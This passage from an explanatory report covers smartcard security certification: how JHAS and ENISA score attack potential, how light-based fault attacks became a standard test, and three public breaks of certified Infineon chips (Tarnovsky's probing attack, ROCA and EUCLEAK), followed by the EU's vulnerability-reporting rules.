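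Schröder's example of power analysis shows how this could distort a score. The attack scored 17 + 10 = 27, including 4 points for an open sample under "appropriate control". The current table has no 4-point level and would give 5 points for sensitive samples or 9 for critical ones, which leave the developer only for the evaluation. With 9 points, the total would be 32, so stricter handling of test devices would turn a fail into a pass without any change to the chip.

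ENISA prevents this by having the evaluator also estimate the score for an attacker who has no open sample. The lower of the two scores counts. If that attacker needed more than a month instead of less, and no other factor changed, the score would be 15 + 10 = 25 and the chip would still fail.

One exception favours the developer. If the attack is not practical without the open sample, the samples are not public, and the developer formally asserts that users cannot reach the same function on a normal device, the attack as a whole counts as not practical. The estimate for the attacker without a sample can then decide the result. When an evaluator uses an open sample, the developer must also assess the threat from "sibling products", on which an attacker may be able to practise. These are devices already on sale that resemble the chip but have fewer protections or more functions.

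#### What only the laboratory knows

An experienced laboratory has another advantage over a thief because it can reuse its own methods. If it has tested several chips from one family and written software to analyse their signals, it may break the next one in days. ENISA tells the laboratory to rate the attack as an outsider would face it, so the rating must include work the laboratory no longer has to do. If the advantage came from open samples in an earlier evaluation, the points for those samples also carry over.

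Without this rule, the most skilled laboratories would give the lowest scores, and developers would have good reason to avoid them. But the rule requires evaluators to guess what outsiders know. If criminals or a foreign intelligence service has developed the same method in secret, the score will be too high, and neither the laboratory nor the certification body is likely to notice.

#### When a new attack stops being new

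The first laboratory to use a new technique counts the time and expertise that went into developing it. The certification body sets a date after which development no longer counts, because otherwise chips would keep getting credit for the difficulty of inventing something that every laboratory now does routinely. Suppose developing a technique takes an expert more than a month, worth 10 points, while a proficient attacker can apply the finished technique in less than a week, worth 4. A chip's score would fall by 6 points when the date arrived, for example from 33 to 27.

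Under the old scheme, the certification body chose the date and JHAS harmonised it between countries, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's 2024 text. That text also described an attack past this point as "mature". The EU version drops the passage with that word and says only that the date is harmonised "under the EUCC scheme", without explaining who harmonises it or what they should look for.

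Boswell gave a rough, tentative account of how attacks entered evaluations ("I think it's something like this"). Researchers first demonstrate an attack in ideal conditions, then refine it and investigate countermeasures. Laboratories and developers adopt it and build test benches, and eventually it is mature enough to become a rated example, though the account includes no test for maturity.

The cut-off date also determines how to score a technique in the confidential catalogue that may be known to every JHAS member but to nobody else. The rule about outsiders suggests that the technique should still earn development points, because a thief would have to invent it. Once the date has passed, it loses those points even if it has never leaked. Setting the date early is a cautious choice that assumes secrets get out, whereas setting it late gives chips credit for the group's ability to keep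 them.

#### After the first success

For exploitation, the guide explicitly assumes that the second attacker has the full script, including the equipment list, the mathematics and the exact place and moment to disturb the chip. It also gives no further points for special analysis software that the first attacker wrote. ENISA calls this assumption the worst case and admits that it is not always right, since rival criminal organisations may not want to share.

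The assumption lowers scores most for products that share a secret. If every device contains the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, the script already includes the key and exploitation generally adds no points. The invented ion-beam attack would fall from 33 points to 15, which is in the lowest band. Leaving aside open samples, special packaging and the exception for very long attacks, identification can add at most 5 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7 = 31 points. A chip with a shared master key would therefore need the top score on all five factors to pass, which is a good reason for designers to give every device its own key.

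### Three months of testing, and no grade above High

An evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months across all the attacks the laboratory tries, but a thief can keep going for as long as the card is worth attacking. Evaluators are therefore supposed to estimate how long the attack would take, regardless of how long they spent on it themselves. They can award the extra points for more than four months only if measurements, rather than intuition or a lucky success, support the extrapolation. If the developer disputes a well-founded estimate, the laboratory has to do extra tests.

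This handles an attack that a laboratory has started and understands, but not one that would have shown its first promising result in the fifth month. People may also mistake the limit on testing for a limit on attackers. A second table on Slegers's slides, headed "Beyond time limit of the attacker (>3 months)?", marks identification time as not practical, which makes the total infinite. The slide has no further explanation and may be only an illustration. Under the current guide, an attack that takes somewhat more than three months to find normally gets 5 points for that time.

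The top band, High, is also very wide. It starts at 31 points, and the table allows totals above 60 even without open samples. The general Common Criteria method has five bands too, and leaves the top one undivided. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists them as running from "basic" (0–9 points) to "high" (20–24) and "beyond-high" (25 or more). These names describe the potential an attacker needs, while the smartcard names describe the attackers a product resists, so a chip that only a beyond-high attacker can break resists High attackers.

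At levels below AVA_VAN.5, the grades above the claimed one help distinguish the weaknesses that remain. At AVA_VAN.3, for example, the Common Criteria method has evaluators report weaknesses that need Moderate or High attack potential, although these do not fail the product. AVA_VAN.5 has no higher grades to separate the remaining weaknesses. The Swedish certification body's *Scheme Note 22* requires evaluators to report only weaknesses in the next category above the claimed one, since they will typically not recognise the most demanding ones.

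For smartcards, the evaluation technical report contains the calculation, so the laboratory, the developer and the certification body know whether a chip passed with 31 points or 45. A buyer cannot tell this from the grade alone. This matters because certification should give assurance that a product stays secure during several years of operation, as *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) says. A chip at 31 can drop below the threshold as soon as one tool becomes cheaper, while a chip at 45 has a wide margin. Developers get no better grade for building in that margin.

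The points also don't measure whether a particular attacker can afford the attack. A €250,000 machine adds as many points as a €5 million one. Points from different factors are interchangeable, so one chip may reach 31 mainly because the attack needs rare machines and specialists, and another because it takes months of work on many samples. The first chip may be safe from a small gang but not from a government laboratory that already has the machines and the staff. *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft European standard, describes the attackers at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 as having "significant resources and skills", which could describe either the gang or the laboratory.

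The method also has trouble with software. GlobalPlatform uses the JHAS ratings but is seeking a method that accounts better for software attacks (*Attack Experts WG for CSVF*, 2026). For physical attacks, the lack of a budget factor matters most when the device holder is rich. Someone with thousands of valuable devices, as the owner of governed AI chips might be, can buy the equipment once and spread its cost over all of them. The table would still give the equipment the same points as it would for an attacker opening a single card.

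## How light-based fault attacks became a required test

Light can make a transistor conduct when it should not. Engineers have known this since the mid-1960s, when they began using pulsed lasers to simulate the effects of radiation on electronics. The security consequences drew little public attention until 2002, when two Cambridge researchers used a camera flash to change the contents of a chip's memory. By 2020, according to *Tamper Resistance*, inducing faults with light had become "a standard security test procedure". Anderson, who wrote that chapter, was one of the two researchers, so he is not a neutral judge of the method's importance, but people involved in certification also recorded its progress.

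### A camera flash and a microcontroller

Skorobogatov and Anderson (2002) described the experiment in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, presented that August at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware. They had found many publications on using lasers to simulate radiation, but none on using them to control what a chip does. They took an ordinary microcontroller with 68 bytes of working memory, opened its package and mounted a second-hand flashgun on the microscope of a probing station. They then filled the memory with known values, fired the flash at a small area and read the memory back. They could set any single bit to 0 or 1 by choosing where the light fell.

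The researchers used the $30 flashgun because they had little money and the laser they owned seemed unsuitable. They later got the same results with an $8 laser pointer on a motorised stage, which could scan the chip automatically. These prices cover only the light source, and the probing station would have cost far more.

Skorobogatov and Anderson called the attack semi-invasive because the attacker has to open the package but does not touch or damage the circuits. It combined some of the precision of probing with some of the low cost of voltage disturbances. Changing a single bit can be enough to defeat a chip. For example, some designs use one storage cell to record whether outsiders may read the memory, and changing that cell removes the protection. The best-designed secure microcontrollers withstood single flashes because their protection depended on several bits.

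The researchers also succeeded against smartcards with the RSA attack, in which one faulty signature reveals the private key. A non-disclosure agreement prevented them from giving the details, which would have been the part most useful to a card thief. In a version written before the conference, they said instead that an American copyright law might make it imprudent for a Russian author to reveal more at a conference in the United States.

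They had also delayed announcing the attack until defences were available, as Kocher had done with power analysis. Their own defence was a circuit design that represents each bit by the signals on a pair of wires and treats one combination of signals as an alarm. It required new chips, so it could not protect cards already in use.

### What the card makers said they knew

The news came out three months before the conference. Markoff (2002) reported in *Vulnerability Is Discovered in Security for Smart Cards* that the researchers had talked to a number of card manufacturers and that several had acknowledged the weakness. One company said its testers had already considered similar attacks and that it believed its products were safe.

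Ten days later Gemplus, then the world's largest smartcard supplier, issued a statement, which SecureIDNews published as *Attacks on smart cards are a current issue in the media* (2002). Gemplus said it had known about such attacks for "a number of years" and had protected its recent products, though earlier ones might be vulnerable. It also objected that the researchers had shown how to cause a fault but not how to recover a secret, and that an attacker would have to adapt the method to more than 60 chip designs.

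Gemplus's claim to prior knowledge is believable, although the company had an obvious reason to play down the news and offered no document or date as support. Cryptographers had explained in 1997 how faulty signatures reveal RSA keys, so a competent card maker had five years to look for ways to cause the faults. Gemplus's objection about secrets looked weak by August, because the conference paper reported a successful attack on an RSA key, although without the details.

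If some companies did know about light attacks, the knowledge had not spread evenly. Several makers conceded that their cards were vulnerable. Boswell, writing from an evaluation laboratory in 2012, listed light attacks among the techniques that "changed expectations for evaluators and developers", which they could hardly have done if every laboratory had already been testing for them. Probably a few firms had understood the problem privately, and the paper made it one that every maker and laboratory had to deal with.

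### From the flashgun to two lasers

The attack appears in Schröder's 2006 JHAS talk as an example of a perturbation attack. The example has an expert attacker and a chip without specific sensors, and its typical tools are a microscope and photo flash, similar to the Cambridge equipment. The attack scored 23 points, with the same value for every factor as the talk's probing attack. To justify the rating, an evaluator had to prove that the error was exploitable, for example by opening an otherwise inaccessible file. JHAS had thus adopted the distinction that Gemplus drew in 2002 between causing a fault and getting something useful from it.

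The example counts the equipment as specialised, which is odd because a camera flash is so cheap. The talk gives no reason for this, but the scoring rules use the highest category among the tools an attack needs, so the rating may come from the microscope or the chemicals for opening the package. If all the equipment had counted as standard, the score would have been 19.

The public record therefore shows a worked JHAS example within four years of the conference paper, though the members could have had one earlier in their confidential catalogue. The rating guide became a mandatory document for Common Criteria evaluations in April 2006, according to the version history in the 2013 edition.

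Attackers and defenders kept responding to each other after that. After light attacks, Boswell lists lasers aimed at the back of the chip, circuit edits made from the back, and "double laser" attacks. The list is undated, but its order looks roughly chronological. In 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson had predicted the move to the back, warning that infrared light could get around a metal shield over the front. Anderson later wrote that optical attacks from the front remained the state of the art for about five years, until the many layers of metal wiring on newer chips got in the way.

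Boswell did not explain the double laser. Presumably it lets an attacker disturb both a calculation and the check that should catch the error, which would be a natural response to chips that withstand a single flash.

Smaller transistors have not stopped light attacks either. In 2020 Anderson reported that light could still cause faults useful to an attacker in chips with 28-nanometre features, although the spot of light is much larger than that. Most smartcards then had features of about 90 nanometres, and the three big vendors had announced products with 40-nanometre features.

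### Where the certification system can only watch

Boswell's tentative account of how an attack enters the Common Criteria has seven stages:

1. Somebody characterises the attack.
2. Somebody demonstrates it in ideal conditions.
3. Researchers refine its practical aspects.
4. They investigate countermeasures.
5. They make the attack clearer and more efficient.
6. Laboratories and developers adopt it, for instance by building test benches.
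7. The attack is mature enough to become a rated example, and so a clear requirement for certification.

Boswell noted that the Common Criteria "can't do much but track" during the first five. A certification body cannot reasonably fail a product over an experiment that only one team can perform. Boswell's list of challenges begins with the word "repeatability", repeated three times.

The Cambridge experiment fits the early stages well, because its target was an ordinary microcontroller running a program the researchers had written for the test. But the countermeasures came earlier than the sequence would place them. The researchers developed a defence before they published, and Gemplus said it already had its own. Delaying publication of an attack can therefore give defenders time to protect at least their new products.

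A laboratory may certify a chip without trying an attack that is still in its early stages and being monitored, and the certificate may stay in use long after the attack has matured. Individual laboratories can try newer attacks, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate which ones did. Boswell wrote that the community had moved "from lab-focussed to criteria-focussed", which probably means that the choice of tests came to depend less on what each laboratory was good at.

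Once an attack reaches the last stage, it adds to the work of every later evaluation. Boswell worried about an "explosion of potential tests" and asked for better ways to check quickly whether a product was susceptible to an attack and to decide which attacks were relevant. Laboratories need not carry out every listed attack, which reduces the added work somewhat. The 2013 guide already assumed that a well-designed product would have defences against light attacks in both its hardware and its software.

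### Which tools became easier to get

The tool tables in successive editions of the rating guide show how the industry's view of access to these tools changed. The 2020, 2024 and 2025 tables are identical, so one column covers all three.

| Tool | 2013 | 2020, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash or other simple light source | Standard | Standard |
| Laser | Specialised | Specialised (high-end workstation) |
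| Probing station | Specialised | Specialised |
| Focused ion beam | Bespoke | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke |
| Scanning electron microscope | Bespoke | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke |
| Emission microscope | Not listed | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke |
| Atomic force microscope | Bespoke | Bespoke |

The equipment ratings for light attack tools did not change. The later tables do not list a simple laser, but a laser pointer would count as standard equipment under the price limits.

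Only the invasive tools changed category. At some point between May 2013 and June 2020, the guide's compilers split focused ion beams and electron microscopes by quality and put the cheaper machines in the specialised category. Emission microscopes, which detect the faint light from switching transistors, first appear in the 2020 table, already split in the same way. In 2013 they may have fallen under a general entry for new failure-analysis tools, which was classed as bespoke.

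The change takes four points off the score of an attack that needs one of the cheaper machines in both phases. A chip that had passed with 31 to 34 points, based on such an attack, would now fail. Under the guide, an attack that uses bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate, but this minimum no longer applies to these attacks.

In the accompanying text, the authorities wrote in 2013 that manufacturers "know the purchasers of these tools and their location". The 2020 edition says only that manufacturers usually have information about the market and where such equipment can be procured. In 2013 a rented tool also got the same rating as a purchased one, while the 2020 edition has the current leeway for rentable machines. These edits suggest that the industry had become less confident that it could track who had access to an ion beam.

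Some outsiders had access long before the category changed. In his thesis, *Semi-invasive attacks*, Skorobogatov thanks the university's materials science department for the use of its focused ion beam. The 2013 guide conceded that universities might provide access to such tools, but treated the skill needed to operate them as the larger obstacle.

The tables are only a rough measure of access, because they record the judgement of a group of industry experts and because purchase price is a poor guide to how many people can use a machine. ENISA promises regular updates to follow the equipment market, yet the 2024 edition and ENISA's own have the same categories as the 2020 edition. Either the market barely changed in five years or the experts saw no reason to revise the list.

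### How the technique spread

Publication is the best-documented channel, and researchers were still using it many years after the Cambridge paper. For example, *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, by Hériveaux, described an attack on a chip that many products use for authentication. Hériveaux works for Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, so a product maker's staff may also publish attacks on other firms' chips.

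However, a publication date does not show when attackers first learned a method. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) described probing, ion-beam work and power analysis, but attackers had already used many of the methods it covered to break pay-TV systems. There is no similar public evidence that criminals used light before 2002. There is also no proof that the Cambridge paper caused laboratories to adopt the test, although the timing and Boswell's list make it likely.

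Academic and industrial research also overlapped. Skorobogatov's thesis credits support from the pay-TV technology company NDS and from Hitachi for some of the laboratory's equipment. Anderson adds that friendly manufacturers gave the Cambridge team samples of their competitors' products to break. The team's published work therefore drew partly on private relationships, and its sponsors may have learned of some findings before anyone else.

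There is firm evidence that JHAS members had a written account of such attacks by 2006. Schröder took the topics for the talk from a collection, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Related Products*, which covered perturbation attacks and the recovery of keys from faults. But nobody outside the group knows when the members added light attacks or whether any laboratory learned the method there instead of from the conference paper. The catalogue may have mattered more for refinements such as the double laser, for which a laboratory would want practical details that papers often leave out, but this is a guess.

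There is almost no public record of staff moving between laboratories. Boswell's worry about "stealing" people suggests that it happened or that members feared it would. Anderson calls skilled reverse engineers the scarce resource, now that people can rent the equipment and buy the software, and reports that Cambridge teaches hardware reverse engineering to graduate students. According to ENISA, the operator of a complex tool may be hired along with the machine. Such people very likely take their methods with them, but no public source documents anyone taking light attacks from one laboratory to another.

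Equipment makers spread techniques by selling ready-made tools for them. Keysight's *Practical Optical Fault Injection on Secure Microcontrollers*, an undated white paper, reports that smartcards with countermeasures were still vulnerable to well-timed laser attacks. Keysight sells test equipment and benefits from such a finding, which calls for some caution, although the result was experimental. The work relied on recognising patterns in the chip's power signal in real time. The tool tables list systems for doing this separately from 2020 on, but not in 2013, though nothing shows that the white paper was the reason.

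A commercial test bench can also lower the skill required for an attack from expert to proficient. If it does so in both phases, the attack scores five points lower. Anderson wrote in 2020 that the market had become large enough for people to make a living selling workstations for optical fault attacks. Public sources do not show how many buyers are laboratories and how many are attackers.

The evidence that attackers rent laboratory time concerns reverse engineering rather than light-based attacks. By the late 1990s some pay-TV pirates were paying commercial laboratories to reverse-engineer chips. The same laboratories did much of their business with chip makers' competitors, who were looking for patent infringements. By 2020 Chinese services charged 30 cents per gate, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard chip. Attackers may be able to rent laser benches in a similar way, but nobody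 has documented it, and an attacker who can manage with a cheap light source has less reason to rent one.

Rules about laboratories' capabilities are the only channel that forces anyone to learn. Common Criteria's *Requirements to perform Integrated Circuit Evaluations* (2006) came out in the same month that the rating guide became mandatory, and the current requirements include lasers. A laboratory that ignored the literature and had no contacts in the industry would still have to acquire a laser and learn to use it before it could test smartcards. The rules apply only to laboratories that want this work, but they also guarantee customers for the makers of laser benches. If that demand made the benches cheaper or easier to use, the rules have helped attackers as well. The tool tables don't show whether this happened, because lasers have stayed in the specialised category, which covers a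 wide range of prices.

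## Three public breaks of certified chips: 2010, 2017 and 2024

Outsiders have publicly broken certified chips several times. In three well-documented cases, the chip or its software came from Infineon, a German company and one of the largest makers of security chips. Such a break can mean that evaluators missed something they should have tested, that the flaw lay outside their tests, or that they knew of the attack and judged it difficult enough to be an acceptable risk.

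### Tarnovsky's needle, 2010

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist who ran the consultancy Flylogic, told the Black Hat conference how he had extracted secrets from an Infineon chip. Chips of the same design were used in satellite television equipment, the Xbox 360 and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which protect encryption keys in personal computers. *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) reports that Tarnovsky dissolved the packaging, got past the protective wiring and used a tiny needle to intercept the signals between the processor and its memory.

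Reports differ on how long the attack took. Robertson gives six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gives about nine and adds that the work used up many chips and needles and that microscope time cost $350 an hour. The attack needed a focused ion beam workstation, according to GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010). LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* put the microscope's price at only about $70,000. Tarnovsky said he had spent most of the time learning: "Once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard."

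*Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010) identifies the chip as a member of the SLE 66CLX360PE family. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified that family at EAL5+ with AVA_VLA.4, the older equivalent of AVA_VAN.5. The certification report, BSI (2008), names Infineon as sponsor and TÜV Informationstechnik as the laboratory. BSI had already certified the same hardware in January 2007, three years before the talk. The certificate database sec-certs lists that earlier certificate as valid until September 2019, more than nine years after the talk.

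Tarnovsky said that Infineon first told him the attack was impossible, then went quiet when he sent video and code. In public, Infineon said it had known during testing that such an attack was possible, but that independent tests had found it needed so much skill that it was unlikely to affect many users. Its public account fits the certification rules, which allow a chip to be certified despite a successful attack if the attack scores at least 31 points.

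The evaluators' own score for Tarnovsky's attack is not public, but a rough estimate from the current table puts it very close to that line. The estimate assumes that he used between 10 and 29 chips and that another expert could repeat the attack in under a week. Finding the attack earns 6 points for time, 5 for expertise, 1 for samples and 5 for bespoke equipment, a total of 17. Repeating it earns 4 for time, 4 for expertise and 6 for equipment, a total of 14. The sum is 31, so the chip would barely pass. If the repeat took less than a day, the sum would be 30 and the chip would fail. If the ion beam counted as specialised, as cheaper models now do, the sum would be 27.

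The attack was therefore probably within the accepted risk, or close enough that evaluators could reasonably have accepted it. JHAS also seems to have known about this kind of attack, since its members were using probing as a worked example in 2006.

Infineon's vice president Joerg Borchert called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". That argument is reasonable for a TPM that holds only its owner's keys, but weak for satellite television or game accessories, where Tarnovsky thought the attack could help pirates and counterfeiters. If every device shares the stolen secret, repeating the attack adds no points and the estimate falls to 17.

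### Weak keys in ROCA, 2017

Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, Ca' Foscari University of Venice and the company Enigma Bridge found the flaw known as ROCA without having to open a chip. They had collected large numbers of RSA keys from smartcards and noticed that keys from Infineon's cryptographic library had an odd statistical pattern.

An RSA key is secure only if its two secret primes are hard to guess. Nemec, Sys and colleagues explained in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that the library constructed its primes with a formula that gave them too little randomness, probably to save time on a slow processor. In a 512-bit key, for example, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness. If a key was of a vulnerable length, anyone who had the public key could compute the private one.

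The researchers' announcement, CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, put the worst-case cost of breaking a key on rented computers at $76 for 1024 bits and about $40,000 for 2048 bits. An ordinary laptop could recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds, so an attacker could choose targets before paying to break any keys. The team had found about 760,000 vulnerable keys. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens' identity cards, 55% had a vulnerable key. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

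The flaw had been present since 2012 at the latest, including in products certified at EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2, an American standard for cryptographic modules. The researchers told Infineon on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Infineon confirmed the flaw and notified affected parties. Microsoft, Google and several computer makers had updates ready by the October announcement. Many smartcards keep the library in read-only memory, so their owners could only replace the cards or avoid the faulty function.

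Accepted risk is not a plausible explanation, because the attack needs only computers and no access to the device, so it could not have scored anywhere near 31 on the shorter keys. More probably, two kinds of test both missed the flaw. The rating guide covers attacks on random number generators, but Infineon's generator worked properly and the library misused its output. BSI's 2008 report on Tarnovsky's chip also left the strength of encryption algorithms out of its rating. That report concerned an earlier product, but it suggests that chip evaluators did not see judging the mathematics as their main job.

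It is unclear whether the evaluators could have read the formula. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library for certification without its source code, but "EUCLEAK", the 2024 paper, says that laboratories see the source code during an evaluation. The evaluators could have found the pattern without the code, as the researchers did using only keys that the cards exported.

Nemec and colleagues blamed secrecy for the delay and criticised certification for awarding points when a design is hard to obtain. Their complaint is reasonable, but openness does not fully solve the problem, since one of their own examples of an earlier key-generation failure comes from Debian, an open-source operating system.

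### The EUCLEAK timing leak, 2024

The third flaw was a kind that laboratories were supposed to look for. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a side-channel attack on Infineon's library. Roche works at NinjaLab, a small French company that tests security chips. The weakness was in the library's implementation of ECDSA, a common digital signature method. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and the time taken by one step of the calculation depended on that number. The library disguised the number with a random mask, but the mask was too short. Roche could work out the number, and then the private key, from electromagnetic measurements.

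The main target was the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. Its owner cannot choose the secret key, which makes it hard to develop an attack on. Roche therefore practised on a programmable smartcard from another maker, Feitian, which contained a similar Infineon chip and was cheap and easy to buy. The rating guide's rule on sibling products covers this approach.

The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper setup would have been enough. After opening the device, an attacker needs a few minutes of measurements and then about a day of computing. Roche thought more engineering could cut the computing to under an hour. Finding the attack took two years, with long pauses.

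#### Checking the count

Roche's abstract cites 14 years and "about 80 highest-level" evaluations. The 14 years run from 2010, the date of the first listed certificates, to publication. The appendix lists 83 certificates and the paper's summary chart adds up to 77, so "about 80" is fair. "Highest-level" is less exact, because 28 of the 83 certificates are for TPMs, which Roche places at AVA_VAN.4. The other 55 are at AVA_VAN.5, and one of them lists no library version.

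The 14-year figure is partly inferred, because Roche completed the attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two more. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that every version of the library was vulnerable.

The count also overstates the number of new examinations. Many of the certificates renew earlier ones (one chip design alone has seven), and evaluators can reuse old results, as BSI recorded them doing in 2008. A leak that the first laboratory missed could remain through several renewals without anyone examining that part of the library again.

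#### Why evaluators missed it

Evaluators would not have accepted the risk from this attack. A generous estimate gives it 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for specialised equipment in the identification phase, and 4 for each in the exploitation phase. The total is 26, and AVA_VAN.5 requires 31. The TPMs needed only 25, so they would pass on this estimate. However, the equipment cost €10,000, which is nearly low enough to count as standard. If it did, the total would drop to 22 and the TPMs would fail too.

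Evaluators may have thought this part of the library was safe. Roche believed that nobody had published a side-channel attack on this way of doing the calculation, and quotes a 2020 research paper that called it safe for that reason. But the uneven timing was visible, and it drew Roche's attention after other attempts had failed. A laboratory with about three months for all its tests might see a masked operation and move on. However, if Roche is right that the laboratory would have had the source code, that should have saved it most of the two years.

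This break is the strongest evidence of the three against the closed system, though it is stronger evidence against the evaluations than against JHAS. The laboratories already had the general technique and the equipment. If one of them had found the leak and told the group, the others could have tested for it. The long run of certificates therefore suggests that nobody found the leak or that somebody found it and kept quiet, and there isn't enough public information to tell which.

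Roche reported the attack to Infineon, the two product makers and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024. By late July Infineon had a working patch, which lengthened the mask. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware in May, but owners cannot update keys they already have. According to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*, Yubico said in its advisory that an attacker would need the device, specialised hardware and detailed knowledge of the target account. Roche also advised people to keep using their keys, because phishing is a much more common danger.

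Within months of publication, the security company NCC Group received a request to reproduce the attack, and its engineers did so. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes their work.

### Where the finders learned their skills

EUCLEAK provides some evidence that attack knowledge moves with people, which is scarce for light attacks. In the paper, Roche thanks Victor Lomné for opening the YubiKeys to identify their chips, tracking down two of the Infineon development kits and proofreading the text. In 2021 the two had published an attack on an older NXP chip, which took about ten hours with the device. Lomné had also written ANSSI's 2016 tutorial on smartcard certification, so he had explained the system from the inside before he helped to break products it had certified.

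There is no sign that confidential material moved too. Roche documents the work step by step, starting from devices anyone could buy, and includes dead ends that would be strange if the team had known where to look. Experience of how evaluators work may have been more useful than any particular secret.

Tarnovsky's army background is weaker evidence, because the reports do not cover what he learned there. The ROCA team came from academic cryptography and built on its own earlier survey of RSA keys. Its members had a skill that chip laboratories may have lacked, which is a point against relying on a closed group of specialists.

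### The developer pays the laboratory

The best-known criticism of the system, *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012), predates the 2017 and 2024 breaks. It contrasted the Common Criteria, under which the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, with the older American scheme, in which the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Murdoch and colleagues warned that developers would want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Authorities can withdraw a poor laboratory's licence, but the three researchers knew of no case where this had happened. Laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business.

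Their worst example was a payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300, from which a criminal could capture PINs with very simple tools. Its advertising mentioned a Common Criteria evaluation, but the researchers could not find out which laboratory had done it and were refused a copy of the report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had certified it.

Defenders of the system can cite the same example, because the failure happened where supervision was missing. BSI wrote in 2008 that it monitors every evaluation to keep procedures, interpretations and ratings uniform. The complaint about secrecy applies less to the Common Criteria than people sometimes suggest. Murdoch and colleagues aimed it mostly at payment schemes that withhold reports from customers disputing a transaction. They approved of the Common Criteria's public certification reports, although the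 attack scores remain confidential.

Supervision did not prevent ROCA or EUCLEAK. BSI issued all but two of the 83 certificates in Roche's list, so one authority reviewed nearly all of the work over 14 years. No public evidence suggests that a laboratory was lenient with Infineon. But an outsider who cannot see which tests were run cannot distinguish a lenient laboratory from an honest one that overlooked the same weakness as its supervisor, because both would lead to the same certificate. Paying laboratories from public funds would address leniency but would not help them find weaknesses that they and their supervisor both overlook.

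### What a short list of breaks can show

Another defence is that certified chips seldom fail in the field. None of the accounts of these three breaks mentions a theft that used the attack. This is some evidence for the defence, particularly for crimes that depend on volume. Pay-TV pirates had to sell their counterfeit cards, which made the problem hard to hide, and a similar trade in cloned passports or bank cards would probably be noticed.

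It is much weaker evidence about whether flaws exist. At the end of 2016, products on sale contained both the ROCA flaw and the EUCLEAK leak, and nobody had publicly reported either. The number of known breaks depends on how many capable people look, what they can legally and practically test, and whether they publish. Roche noted that small companies find it complicated to attack products critical to governments, even as a demonstration. Passports and identity cards may have a clean record partly because fewer independent researchers try to attack them.

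A theft might also go unnoticed. Someone who copied the key from a YubiKey and returned the device could log in as its owner, and only a service that checked the device's usage counter might notice. An intelligence service that had such a method would not announce it. Ordinary criminals may ignore a weak chip because phishing is cheaper. If so, the low number of thefts is little evidence that the chip is secure.

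All three cases involve Infineon, but its chips are not necessarily worse than others. Researchers tend to choose common products, and the same French team broke an NXP chip in 2021. The cases show that a flaw can go undetected through many evaluations. The share of certified chips that have one is unknown, because nobody has attacked a random sample and published all the results, including the failed attacks.

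### What EU law now requires

When BSI certified the chip Tarnovsky broke, it recommended regular reassessment because attack methods evolve, but this happened only if the sponsor applied for it. The EUCC, set out in Implementing Regulation 2024/482, instead requires a certificate holder that learns of a potential vulnerability to analyse its impact, where applicable by calculating the attack potential. If the product probably no longer meets the terms of its certificate, the holder must report to the certification body and propose a remedy, and the body then reviews the certificate. If the flaw is too easy to exploit and has no remedy, the certificate is withdrawn. The regulation also restricts who may see details of how to exploit a vulnerability.

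The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements, has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers report through a single online system, which ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes. The act's full technical requirements follow in December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

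A flaw is "actively exploited" if attackers have used it in a real attack, according to TechTarget. On the public evidence, none of the three breaks met that condition when the researchers contacted Infineon, so none would have triggered the 24-hour reporting deadline. The researchers could still have agreed to wait eight months, as the ROCA team did. A laboratory can likewise bring a new attack to JHAS without triggering a report, as long as nobody is using it against real products.

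Once somebody is exploiting a weakness, it becomes harder to keep secret. The manufacturer must report it to the authorities, though not to the public, so within three days more people know about a weakness that may have no fix. If a card's software can't be updated, the 14-day deadline for the final report may not start until the manufacturer has a replacement to offer. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance confirms that the duty to report continues after support ends, although manufacturers need not search their past products for problems.

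The duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and the law firm notes that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period. A warning at a closed meeting that criminals are using an attack on a member's chip would presumably start it too. Members of a group like JHAS may have to decide whether to pass on such a warning, knowing that the chip's maker would have a day to report it.

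## More open ways of sharing attack knowledge

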